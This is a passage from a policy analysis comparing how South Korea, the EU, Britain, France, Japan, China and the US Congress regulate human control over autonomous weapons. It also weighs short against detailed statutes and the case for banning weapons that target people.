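Kim Myung-joo, who heads the country's AI Safety Institute, has been more specific. In September he argued that as military AI becomes more autonomous, people will find it hard to intervene in every decision, so they need a way to stop the system and check it when necessary. *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "국방 AI, 자율성 커질수록 '멈출 장치' 필요"* (김, 2026) reports that he called for controllability and traceability, which correspond roughly to the stop controls and engagement records in the US bills. However, his institute's legal basis is the AI Basic Act, so the defence ministry can treat his recommendations as advice.

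### A sentry gun on the Korean border

The detailed rules would have to settle what human intervention to require for weapons such as the SGR-A1, a sentry gun designed for the border with North Korea that Samsung unveiled in 2006. The gun can detect a person and issue a challenge through a loudspeaker, but reports have long disagreed about whether it can also fire without an operator's approval.

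Time is much less of a problem here than with a gun on a ship. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second takes nearly seven minutes to cover 600 metres. A soldier at a screen therefore has time to look closely, call out, fire a warning shot and ask an officer what to do. The person may be an infiltrator, but North Koreans also occasionally walk across the border to defect. South Korea could require a human to approve every shot at an individual and give up very little. An assault by hundreds of soldiers would leave less time, and a missile less still. A single rule for every automated gun in the country would therefore either be too strict for defence against missiles or give defectors too little protection.

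A duty to follow the rules of engagement would be unusually complicated in South Korea, because it doesn't write all of those rules alone. The United Nations Command, led by an American general, oversees the armistice and has issued rules of engagement for the border zone. In a war, the same general would also have operational control of most South Korean forces through a combined command. South Korea and the United States plan to transfer that control to a South Korean general, but 이 reports that they will set the date only after verifying that the future combined command is fully operational. Until then, a South Korean statute that tied weapons to the rules of engagement would partly enforce a foreign officer's orders.

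The defence ministry also told the committee about an amendment to the law on military service that would give soldiers a legal basis for refusing unlawful orders. The amendment was a response to the illegal declaration of martial law in December 2024 and had nothing to do with AI. But the right to refuse is more useful if a soldier must approve each shot, because a conscript can then decline to fire on a defector with raised hands. If an officer has already set the gun to fire by itself, the conscript may have no chance to refuse.

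### How general AI laws exempt the military

Article 4 of South Korea's AI Basic Act excludes national defence, as CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea’s Challenges* notes. Under the text that legislators debated in December 2024, a presidential decree would define which defence and security systems the exclusion covers. Kim Yong-min, then an opposition member of the judiciary committee, objected to leaving the scope to the president. The science ministry replied that "follow-up legislation can be enacted", according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. Legislators submitted the defence bill 13 months later.

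The exclusion removes useful duties. Asia Business Daily describes the act's "high-impact" category as AI that can significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Businesses that supply such AI must arrange human supervision, keep records and, as far as technically possible, explain its results. A munition that chooses its own targets would fit the description better than almost anything else, but the exclusion exempts it from these duties.

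The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but Article 2 exempts any system used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Under Article 14, makers of high-risk systems, which include software that sorts job applications, must design them so that the people in charge can understand their capacities and limitations, watch for automation bias, disregard their output, and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. These requirements are very close to those the US Senate bills would set for weapons.

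The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. Suppose a company sells the same face-recognition software to a police force and to an army. The police version must comply with the Act. Two people must normally confirm a match before the police act on it, although EU or national law can lift that requirement for them. The Act requires no confirmation for the army's version, which is built into a munition that looks for a particular commander. If the army later lends its system to the police, the Act applies to that use.

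EU legislators had grounds for the exemption, since the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states and, according to the Act's preamble, international law is the more suitable framework for lethal force. Some of the Act's methods would also work badly for weapons. For example, many suppliers must register high-risk systems in an EU database, and few defence ministries would want to disclose new weapons to an enemy that way. But these reasons justify a different procedure for weapons better than they justify having no equivalent of Article 14, because an army could test a stop control in secret.

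Member states have repeated the exemption in their own laws. Italy's AI law, Law 132 of 2025, does not cover the armed forces' national defence activities, but requires those activities to respect constitutional rights. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which is open to countries outside Europe, also excludes national defence.

A few other rules cover part of the gap. All EU members, Britain, Japan and South Korea are parties to Additional Protocol I, so a treaty, and not only their own policy, requires them to review new weapons for legality. The protocol doesn't require that a human be able to stop the weapon, and governments rarely publish the reviews. NATO's 2021 principles on AI call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but they aren't legally binding.

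### The condition on EU defence grants

The EU's 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund comes closer to a statutory requirement. The fund pays for joint military research and development. Under Article 10, it may not support lethal autonomous weapons that lack the possibility of "meaningful human control" over decisions to select and engage targets in strikes against humans. The regulation binds directly throughout the EU, and defence ministries cannot waive it.

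The clause has two large gaps. It covers only strikes "against humans", so a company developing a munition to destroy radar vehicles could argue that its target is an object, even though the radar's crew would probably die. It also requires only the *possibility* of control, so a munition that can attack by itself might qualify if it also has a mode in which a soldier approves each target.

The regulation does not define "meaningful" either. The European Commission runs the fund, screens proposals with outside experts for ethical problems, and can ask applicants to change a project. In practice, these officials and experts decide how much control is enough, and others see little of their reasoning about individual weapons.

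The fund has about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, or a little over €1.1 billion a year, while EU countries spent about €343 billion on defence in 2024. It makes up a much larger share of spending on defence research, so a company that wants a grant has good reason to include some form of human control from the start, although a government that pays for the same munition from its own budget can leave that control out.

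### Britain's policy and manual

Britain has no statute on autonomous weapons. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a policy statement published by the Ministry of Defence in June 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry explained that this could mean real-time supervision, or control through limits that people set on the system's operation beforehand.

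The staff officer who sent a munition to search a valley for an hour, with no radio link, had set its target type, area and time limit. Under the second option in the British policy, those settings might count as enough involvement. Whether they do depends on what officials consider appropriate, as with "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the American directive.

"Involvement" is also a looser term than "judgement" and "control", which diplomats have argued over in Geneva. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (오, 2026) describes the definitions that Pakistan's delegation proposed there in September 2025. Under these definitions, judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control means being able to act on those decisions by starting or stopping an attack or changing its method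 or target. A person could be involved in an attack without exercising either, for instance by loading the software.

The 2022 statement also has a responsibility principle, which requires the ministry to define how humans control a system throughout its life. Its understanding principle requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of the system and its outputs, and designers to build in the means for it. The understanding principle is the British counterpart to the duty of operator awareness, though it doesn't specify what a soldier must know about the system's typical mistakes.

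The UK Ministry of Defence set out the detailed rules in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, an internal manual on dependable AI published in November 2024. The manual applies across the department and covers all military AI, from logistics software to weapons, at every stage from planning to disposal. Each major part of the department must have a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and refer the serious ones to more senior staff.

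The manual binds British staff only as an instruction from their employer. The ministry can rewrite it without asking Parliament, and a victim of a strike could hardly sue over a missing risk assessment. Parliament has to renew the legislation on the armed forces at least every five years, and it could add a duty of human control when it does.

A committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of Parliament, examined the policy in 2023. It wanted the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, partly because a ministry can't easily apply a policy to a category it has not defined. The government refused, arguing among other things that a definition might not keep up with the technology. That concern has some merit, since diplomats have struggled with the phrase "operating together". But the Pentagon has had a definition since 2012 and has changed both its weapons and its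 policy since. Without a definition, a British project team has no clear test for when the strictest checks should begin.

The ministry's plans for faster targeting will put more strain on the policy. In its 2025 Strategic Defence Review, the government promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 that would link sensors, the people who decide on attacks, and weapons. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties under Britain's plans for autonomous targeting, and criticises the ministry's failure to record civilian harm.

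Suppose such a network sends one officer 60 possible targets an hour. That leaves a minute for each, about as long as the Patriot crew had before they shot down a British Tornado in 2003. The officer would be involved in every attack, but to judge whether that involvement was good enough, the ministry would need to know, among other things, how often approved targets turned out to be civilians. For years it acknowledged only one civilian death from its bombing campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. If the ministry cannot find most of the mistakes its human crews make, it will have trouble judging whether a faster system makes more.

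### Where France and Japan draw the line

France and Japan both reject "fully autonomous" lethal weapons, a category far narrower than what the Pentagon calls autonomous.

Florence Parly, then France's armed forces minister, promised in April 2019 that the country would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine acting with full autonomy. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee built on this promise by distinguishing two kinds of weapon. A fully autonomous lethal weapon can change its own operating rules, particularly those on engaging targets, beyond the limits humans have set, and can decide to act without military commanders assessing the situation. The committee held that France should not use such weapons. A partially autonomous lethal weapon may identify and engage targets by itself, but only within limits a commander has set on time, area and other conditions. The committee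 considered these weapons acceptable, subject to safeguards.

The valley munition is autonomous under the American definition but seems only partially autonomous under the French one, because it cannot widen its search box or extend its deadline, and an officer assessed the valley before launch. France could therefore field it without breaking the minister's promise.

The French definition does rule out some weapons that could realistically be built. Engineers might build a munition that learns during its flight and starts attacking fuel lorries after finding that they usually travel with radars. France would have to reject it, however accurate it was. But the definition governs who sets the limits, not how well they protect people. It would do little for the surrendering radar crew, because the munition in that example killed them while staying within its limits.

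The French texts are a minister's commitment and an advisory opinion. They carry political weight, and the armed forces ministry bases its position on them. But a later minister could drop the distinction in a speech. A French soldier's duties come from orders and rules of engagement, which are mostly secret.

Japan has turned a similar commitment into a procedure. In June 2025 its defence ministry issued guidelines on using AI responsibly in the research and development of defence equipment. Officials first classify each project as high or low risk, according to how much the AI affects the equipment's destructive power. A missile that uses AI to identify its target would be high-risk, while software that predicts when an engine needs repair would not. High-risk projects then go through a legal and policy review, which checks compliance with international and domestic law and rejects fully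 autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. A technical review follows, covering matters such as human responsibility, the operator's understanding of the system, reliability and safety.

This improves on the French approach because somebody has to examine each project and record a result before the money is spent. The strictest checks also depend on what the AI does, so a maker can't avoid them by calling a weapon semi-autonomous. The valley munition would plainly be high-risk. The reviewers would then have to decide whether settings entered an hour before an attack count as human involvement, and the guidelines allow either answer.

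Japan's guidelines are for research and development, so they don't set how large a search area a commander may allow. They also may not cover weapons that Japan buys ready-made. Its forces have tested foreign attack drones, and a drone already in production abroad has no Japanese development stage at which the ministry could review it. It would make sense for the ministry to apply the same questions to purchases, since a buyer usually knows less about a weapon's software than the company that wrote it.

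### China's two categories

China has published no military rule comparable to Directive 3000.09, but in a 2022 paper submitted to the expert group in Geneva, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five basic features: it is lethal; no human intervenes or exercises control at any point during its task; nobody can stop it once it has started; it kills indiscriminately; and it can learn and expand its abilities beyond what people expect. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it always remains under human control and people can suspend it at any time.

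A ban limited to weapons with all five features would cover almost nothing. Armed forces have little use for a weapon that kills at random and that they cannot stop, and the law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate weapons.

The two categories also leave some weapons unclassified. The valley munition is lethal and nobody can call it back, but it doesn't count as unacceptable because it doesn't kill indiscriminately by design or rewrite its own abilities. It also doesn't qualify as acceptable, because nobody can suspend it. Many of the weapons that countries are now buying could fit neither category, and the paper contains no guidance on what should happen to them.

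China's test for an acceptable weapon requires that people can suspend it "at any time", which would rule out every autonomous munition without a working communications link. The test would be stricter than the British, French or Japanese policy if China applied it to its own forces, but no public order tells Chinese officers to follow it.

### What governments say in Geneva

Diplomatic statements are often the only public evidence of a government's view. At the expert group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, states discussed the June draft, which would have required them to be able to sufficiently predict, rely on, trace and explain a weapon's operation. Italy supported the parts on tracing and explaining, arguing that they help prevent unintended engagements and let those responsible find and correct bias. Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "traceability"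 were unclear.

오 reports that a representative of the University of Nottingham answered by defining traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing the weapon's inputs, outputs and actions, and predictability as being able to anticipate its behaviour and performance reliably in foreseeable conditions of use. Turkey's delegation replied that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan's answered that nobody was asking for it. The two positions were closer than they sounded, and a national test standard could settle the matter by setting an error rate. The final report omitted all four requirements.

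It also dropped a clause that required a human to make or approve any substantial change to the targets or mission limits of a weapon already in operation. The clause was close to the line France draws between full and partial autonomy, so adopting it would have moved one country's policy closer to a common rule. States also removed a limit on the number of engagements a weapon may carry out by itself, and a duty to review a weapon again after changes that affect how it selects or engages targets.

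Israel's delegation objected to another clause, which would have prohibited using a weapon if the user could not foresee and limit its effects as the law of armed conflict requires. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, and that unexpected things often happen in war. The United States called the clause redundant. Austria's delegate could not understand the objections, since the clause had long been in the draft and nobody had challenged it.

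Israel's reading would make the valley munition easier to use. An officer who checked the road at 05:00 and found no ambulances could argue that the check was a reasonable effort. The deleted clause would also have required the officer to foresee and limit what the munition might do at 05:40.

A government's statement in Geneva doesn't regulate its armed forces. Italy's statement doesn't prohibit an Italian officer from buying a weapon that nobody can explain, and Italy's AI law exempts the armed forces. A government that supported the deleted clauses could put them in its own defence regulations without waiting for other countries.

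| Country or body | Legal form | Main wording | Who writes the detail | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Bill submitted in January 2026; the AI Basic Act excludes defence | "Safe and responsible use" of defence AI, as MLex summarises the proposal | Probably the president, by decree, and the defence ministry | The bill is public; ministry orders may not be |
| European Union: Defence Fund | Binding regulation, for grants only | Possibility of "meaningful human control" in strikes against humans | The European Commission | The regulation is; assessments of individual weapons mostly are not |
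| European Union: AI Act | Binding regulation that exempts the military | None for weapons | Member states, if they choose to | Varies by country |
| Italy | AI statute that exempts the armed forces' defence activities | Respect for constitutional rights | The defence ministry and armed forces | The statute is |
| Britain | Ministry policy (2022) and manual JSP 936 (2024) | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | The Ministry of Defence | The policy and the manual's main rules are; weapon reviews are not |
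| France | Minister's commitment (2019) and ethics committee opinion (2021) | No lethal weapon that can exceed human-set limits by itself | The armed forces ministry and commanders | The opinion is; operational orders are not |
| Japan | Ministry guidelines for research and development (2025) | No fully autonomous lethal weapons; extra reviews for high-risk AI | The defence ministry | The guidelines are; project reviews mostly are not |
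| China | Diplomatic paper (2022) | Acceptable weapons stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time | The military authorities | The paper is; no public military rule is apparent |

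## How much a statute should specify

A legislature could require human control of autonomous weapons in one sentence and leave the details to the defence ministry, or it could set response times and list the controls that every weapon must have. The choice depends partly on how much legislators trust future ministers to want the rule to work.

### The case for a short statute

Supporters of a short statute argue that technology changes faster than law. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of Maven, the Pentagon's software for finding objects in drone and satellite images. Maven was trained on images of the Middle East and Afghanistan and was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine until its training data included satellite images of that country. If a statute had specified the training data, Congress would have had to amend the statute in the first weeks of a war.

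But Congress passes a defence act every year, while the Pentagon took more than ten years to replace the 2012 version of its directive. Some of what a statute would cover also hardly changes, since newer software doesn't make operators react faster. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that it is easier to require a stop control before a weapon is purchased than to wait and add one later, because weapons programmes gain supporters and forces come to depend on what they have.

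Another argument for a short statute is that weapons differ too much for one rule. Congress can write separate rules for separate kinds of weapon, as the bills do when they exempt supervised missile interceptors, but each kind then needs a definition. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that people don't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions.

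New weapons can also be hard to classify as autonomous or not. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, which tracks drones and automatically aims a firearm at them, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. Whether a gun like this counts as autonomous may depend on a single software setting. This is a good reason not to apply one number to every weapon, but a weaker objection to a rule based on something testers can measure, such as how long the operator has before the weapon fires.

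Precise limits might also tell an enemy how to exploit them. If an enemy knew that a munition broke off its attack whenever it detected more than six people near a radar, it could make seven people stand beside each radar. That number should stay secret. But an enemy gains little from knowing that an order to abort must reach the munition within a second, so a statute could safely include limits on the equipment and leave out limits that depend on the target. Enemies can also discover how a weapon behaves without reading the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a demonstration in which pieces of tape on a stop sign caused image-recognition software to classify it as a speed limit sign.

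The last argument is that commanders need discretion because legislators cannot foresee every battle. Many of the proposed rules would give commanders more choice. For example, requiring manufacturers to include a stop control gives commanders the option of using it. Requiring a human to approve each attack would reduce their discretion, because a drone that had lost its link could not attack. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers jamming the strongest military case for autonomy, which helps explain why its proposal for a five-second window lets commanders waive the requirement.

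### The case for detail in the statute

The main argument for a detailed statute is that officials can withdraw a directive that binds them. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Kelly's amendment would keep humans involved in decisions to kill, effectively overriding President Trump's June 2026 order to update Directive 3000.09.

The directive has been more stable than this argument implies, since its main sentence has lasted 14 years under three presidents. A Secretary could still read the same vague words narrowly if they were in a statute, but would have to defend that reading to Congress.

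Supporters of detailed statutes also argue that nobody can test vague wording. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" gives a tester nothing to measure, but a rule does not always need a number to be testable. The legal scholar Elliot Winter, writing in JURIST, quotes Amanda Musco Eklund's survey of wording that other scholars have proposed. Some would require that a human be able to intervene "at any point in time", which testers could check by sending abort orders at random moments during a flight. Others would require "sufficient time for deliberation", which testers could check only after deciding how much time is sufficient.

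A statute can set detailed, testable rules for the moment of firing and still fail to prevent a disaster if it leaves out the maintenance of target lists. On the first day of the US war with Iran in 2026, a missile attack on a school killed 175 people, most of them young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that old information had led Maven to target the school, which had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest. If he is right, a stop button and a five-second window would have made no difference unless the operator knew that the database was out of date.

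Secrecy is another reason to put detail in a statute. Rules of engagement and weapon reviews are mostly secret, so the public cannot tell whether they are strict. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned both armed services committees in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that defence contractors, technology companies and executive officials will set the rules "with no clear law to follow" if Congress does not act.

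A published statutory standard would let engineers, journalists and allied governments ask the defence department whether a particular munition meets it. The statute would not reveal the answer, and the limits for a particular location would have to stay secret. Legislators with security clearances can already read some of the material withheld from the public.

Supporters of detail also point out that qualifiers can leave a duty with no force, as those in Kelly's U.S. Senate bill could do to its clauses on supervision and intervention. The bill also requires weapons to operate consistently with American and international law, including the law of armed conflict, but only "to the maximum extent practicable". Read literally, the clause requires a weapon to be lawful only as far as is practicable. Kelly surely did not intend this reading, and the clause cannot loosen the law of armed conflict,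 which binds the department anyway. The drafters put the qualifier at the top of a list of design requirements, so it applies even to legal compliance, which should have no exceptions.

This example counts more against vague qualifiers than in favour of long statutes, since a longer list gives negotiators more places to add such qualifiers. Some exceptions are necessary, because a torpedo deep under water may be unable to receive an order. Drafters could name the exception ("weapons that operate under water") and the official who must approve any others. The department would then have to show that a munition fits the exception, and could not just decide that a stop control was inappropriate.

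### Four ways to write the duty

A Secretary of Defense might want to field a loitering munition that searches for targets with no radio link. How much a statute hinders this depends on how Congress drafted it.

Congress could set a numerical minimum, such as the five-second window that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes. The Secretary could not reinterpret five seconds as two, but could use waivers and exclusions, or exploit any uncertainty about when the window starts. If it starts when the munition recognises a lorry, and the picture takes four seconds to reach the operator, the operator has one second left. A carefully drafted statute would therefore start the window when the picture appears on the operator's screen.

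Numbers also go out of date. Better displays might let operators assess a target in three seconds, and a five-second minimum would then waste two seconds on every attack. New research might also show that operators need eight. Congress could instead require enough time for trained operators to judge 90% of test cases correctly. The required time would then change with the equipment, but the department would choose the test cases and could make them easy.

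A **list of design features**, as in Kelly's bill, would guarantee that a means of intervention exists even if the directive were withdrawn. The Secretary would try to rely on the qualifiers or do the minimum needed to comply. A stop control that takes ten seconds to work would meet the requirement but would be useless if the weapon's final dive lasts ten seconds.

Lists of required functions should last longer than numerical requirements, because "a way to stop the attack" can cover a radio, a cable or something not yet invented. Such lists work less well when the weapon is a network. If 200 drones share sensor data and reassign targets among themselves, the law has to specify whether the operator must be able to stop one drone, one attack or the whole network.

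Drafters can also leave out an important function. In April 2026 the chair of the United Nations expert group listed five measures for states to take:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command
- ensure that people can anticipate and control its effects
- prevent it from significantly changing its own mission
- ensure that people can deactivate it in time
- confine it to a defined area

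Winter argues that this list neglects how far an operator should be able to intervene in an attack. For example, an operator who can only switch a munition off cannot redirect it from a lorry to the radar behind it.

In addition to the list of features, Americans for Responsible Innovation would require the maker to provide a "model card" before the department awarded a contract. The card would describe the AI's training data and its gaps, the conditions in which testers have validated the AI, its known failures, and the uses for which it is not certified. Officers using Maven might have learned from such a card that the software had not been trained on images of Ukraine. The requirement suits a technology that changes quickly, because the maker can update the card without Congress having to change what it must cover. It would not prevent a Secretary from buying a munition despite the limitations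 disclosed on its card.

A statute can also require officials to **issue rules by a deadline**. Schiff's bill in the U.S. Senate gives the Secretary 90 days to issue rules on the chain of command for operations with the weapons it covers, and these must mirror the rules for operations without them. Kelly's bill gives the chief weapons tester 18 months to publish test standards. It also directs the Secretary to develop guidelines on the use of AI, but does not set a deadline or specify their contents.

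This technique adapts most easily to new technology, because officials can revise the rules without a vote. For the same reason, it is the weakest protection against a hostile Secretary, who could wait until the deadline and then issue short, vague rules. Schiff reduces that risk by specifying what the rules must achieve.

The Secretary might also miss the deadline. The Pentagon missed the President's 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09, and it has less reason to hurry for Congress. Legislators can penalise delay by restricting officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate's defence bill contains many such restrictions.

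Congress has used a stronger method in environmental law. In 1984 it ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste, with a ban on burying the waste to take effect if the agency missed the final deadline. A weapons statute could similarly bar the department from fielding new autonomous munitions after 18 months if the tester had not published standards by then. Officials who wanted the munitions would then have a strong reason to get the standards finished, though perhaps not to make them strict.

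Schiff's bill also uses the last technique, **freezing an existing policy**. It refers to the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI as they stood in January 2025, so a later Secretary could not weaken the statutory duty by revising them. The department has already accepted these principles, so its officials would find it harder to call the duty unworkable.

Even if a statute freezes the wording of a policy, officials can still change how they interpret it. One of the 2020 principles calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", so a Secretary could, without changing the text, issue a memorandum saying that it is appropriate for a weapon to search for an hour without a communications link.

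The main drawback is that the law may no longer fit once the department reorganises or the technology changes. The Schiff bill fixes in law both the principles and the 2022 plan, which assigns tasks to particular Pentagon offices that a later Secretary may abolish. The bill eases this problem by requiring consistency with the two documents "but not limited to" them, so the department can add stricter rules for new technology. However, it would still need Congress to remove a rule that no longer made sense.

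| Technique | If a government wants to weaken the rule | If the technology changes |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical minimum | The number holds, but officials may use waivers, exclusions and disputes over when the time starts | Congress has to change the number |
| Required design features | The features remain, though perhaps in a slow or minimal form | Broad functions last; a list written for single weapons may not fit networks |
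| Duty to issue rules by a deadline | A rule must exist, but it may be weak or late | Officials can update it quickly |
| Policy frozen at a date | The old text still applies, but officials can reinterpret it | Outdated parts stay in force until Congress acts |

These techniques work better together. A statute could require a stop control that works throughout the flight and make the tester publish the maximum delay by a certain date. It could also let later versions shorten that delay but require a vote in Congress to lengthen it. The Secretary could then field the munition without a link only if Congress had written an exception for it. This would be inconvenient if a new kind of munition had good reasons for needing a longer delay, but the department could explain those reasons when Congress considers the next year's defence bill.

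### Who wants what

The Pentagon keeps its human-intervention rule in a directive and is trying to field autonomous weapons quickly. Secretary Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Two months later, the leaders of Project Agincourt, a Pentagon initiative, issued near-term deadlines for setting it up, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

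The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft would make human judgment over force a legal requirement, and it also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. These aims can be compatible, since troops are more likely to use a weapon that they trust and can stop. However, officials can count the munitions they have fielded but not "appropriate levels of human judgment", so a department under pressure to show progress will probably concentrate on the number of weapons.

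The draft also provides for a command to handle robotic and autonomous systems. According to the Arms Control Association, its duties would include joint training and developing doctrine. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary describes the provision as "permitting" such a command. If the department creates it, officers whose job is to expand the use of these weapons may also write much of the guidance on supervising them. That is a reason to set the minimum standards in the statute or leave them to the chief tester.

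The committee was less willing to delegate on other subjects. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the draft as the committee's first attempt to regulate AI. The draft would ban automated nuclear launch and the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. For lethal force other than nuclear launch, it relies on the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Senators were evidently willing to write firm prohibitions where they agreed.

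The sponsors of the separate bills do not oppose military AI in general. Senator Schiff sees "good reasons" to use it for national security, as long as people in the chain of command remain responsible for lethal force (Senator Schiff's office, 2026). Kelly got much of his bill into the committee's draft but voted against the whole defence bill, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and the administration's lack of transparency over the war with Iran.

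Republican Tom Barrett and Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs sponsored the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, a House bill of 17 July 2026. The bill would put human oversight into federal law but exempt missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

The press release from Representative Sara Jacobs's office, *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), describes a rule that would allow an "intentionally lethal strike" only if people meaningfully oversee the weapon or a person makes the decision. If the bill itself uses "or" in this way, an operator who only watches the munition might satisfy the rule. As with the EU's grant condition, lawyers could also argue that the rule does not cover a munition aimed at a radar.

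Civil-society groups mostly want Congress to set a minimum that the Pentagon cannot remove. The Center for American Progress asked for robust guardrails, and Axios reports that a coalition of faith leaders called in April for a requirement of meaningful human control. Americans for Responsible Innovation told the committees that it did not want to take away a commander's authority "to fight as the mission demands". Winter would go further and considers direct human control at all times the safest option, a standard that a ship's gun in automatic mode could not meet.

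### The case for banning attacks on people

Some critics believe no wording on human control would be enough for autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (law and policy blog, 3 December 2026) calls on states to revisit a specific ban on these weapons.

A person's legal status can change in a second. A soldier who drops a rifle and raises both hands is no longer a lawful target, and a civilian who picks up a rifle to move it out of a child's reach does not become one. A radar vehicle, by contrast, stays the same kind of object when its crew surrender. Sensors detect shapes, heat and movement, and software has to infer the rest. In a 2023 paper for the expert group in Geneva, which Winter quotes, the State of Palestine warned that a system "may associate all military-aged males with combatancy".

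A duty of human intervention would help only if the supervisor noticed the mistake in time. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that supervision tends to become rubber-stamping when decisions come quickly, and uses this to argue for a minimum decision window. Supporters of a ban can use the same evidence to argue that, if people under pressure usually approve what the machine proposes, the law should prohibit weapons that kill by default unless a person objects.

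Supporters of a ban also make a moral argument that does not depend on error rates. They hold that a human being should decide whether to kill another, and that matching a sensor reading to a stored profile is not such a decision.

Suppose that tests showed a sentry gun wrongly firing at 1 in 1,000 people who approached it, while soldiers wrongly fired at 5 in 1,000. A ban on the gun would then lead to four more deaths for every 1,000 encounters. Supporters of the ban could reply that tests rarely represent real fighting, and that commanders would put a cheap gun that needs no rest in many more places. If the figures still held up, supporters of the ban would have to accept the extra deaths to uphold their principle, which many people would find hard to defend.

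A ban would be easier to check than a standard such as "appropriate levels of human judgment". Congress could write that no weapon may attack a person unless a human has selected that person as the target, which would leave the department little discretion. An inspector would check whether the weapon has a target profile of people, without having to judge how much control is meaningful. But a unit could load such a profile as software in minutes, so the ban would need inspections after updates as well as before purchase.

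States have taken this approach with landmines. In 1996 they tightened a protocol on anti-personnel mines, partly by requiring some of them to destroy or deactivate themselves. Many governments considered this inadequate and agreed the next year on a separate treaty banning mines designed to explode when a person approaches or touches them. The treaty still allows mines that a soldier sets off by command, so whether it bans a mine depends on whether a soldier or the victim triggers the explosion.

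The mine ban also shows the limits of this approach. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving. Governments may likewise abandon a ban on autonomous weapons when they feel most threatened. A domestic statute would not bind the enemy, and soldiers facing a massed infantry attack might ask why their autonomous guns need human approval to fire.

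The ban would also leave some people unprotected from autonomous weapons. The mine treaty does not cover mines designed to destroy vehicles, and similarly, a ban on targeting people would not cover a munition that targets radars. Such a munition could still dive at a radar while the surrendering crew stood beside it. Legislators who adopted the ban would therefore still need rules on search areas, stop controls and operators' knowledge for every weapon that targets objects.
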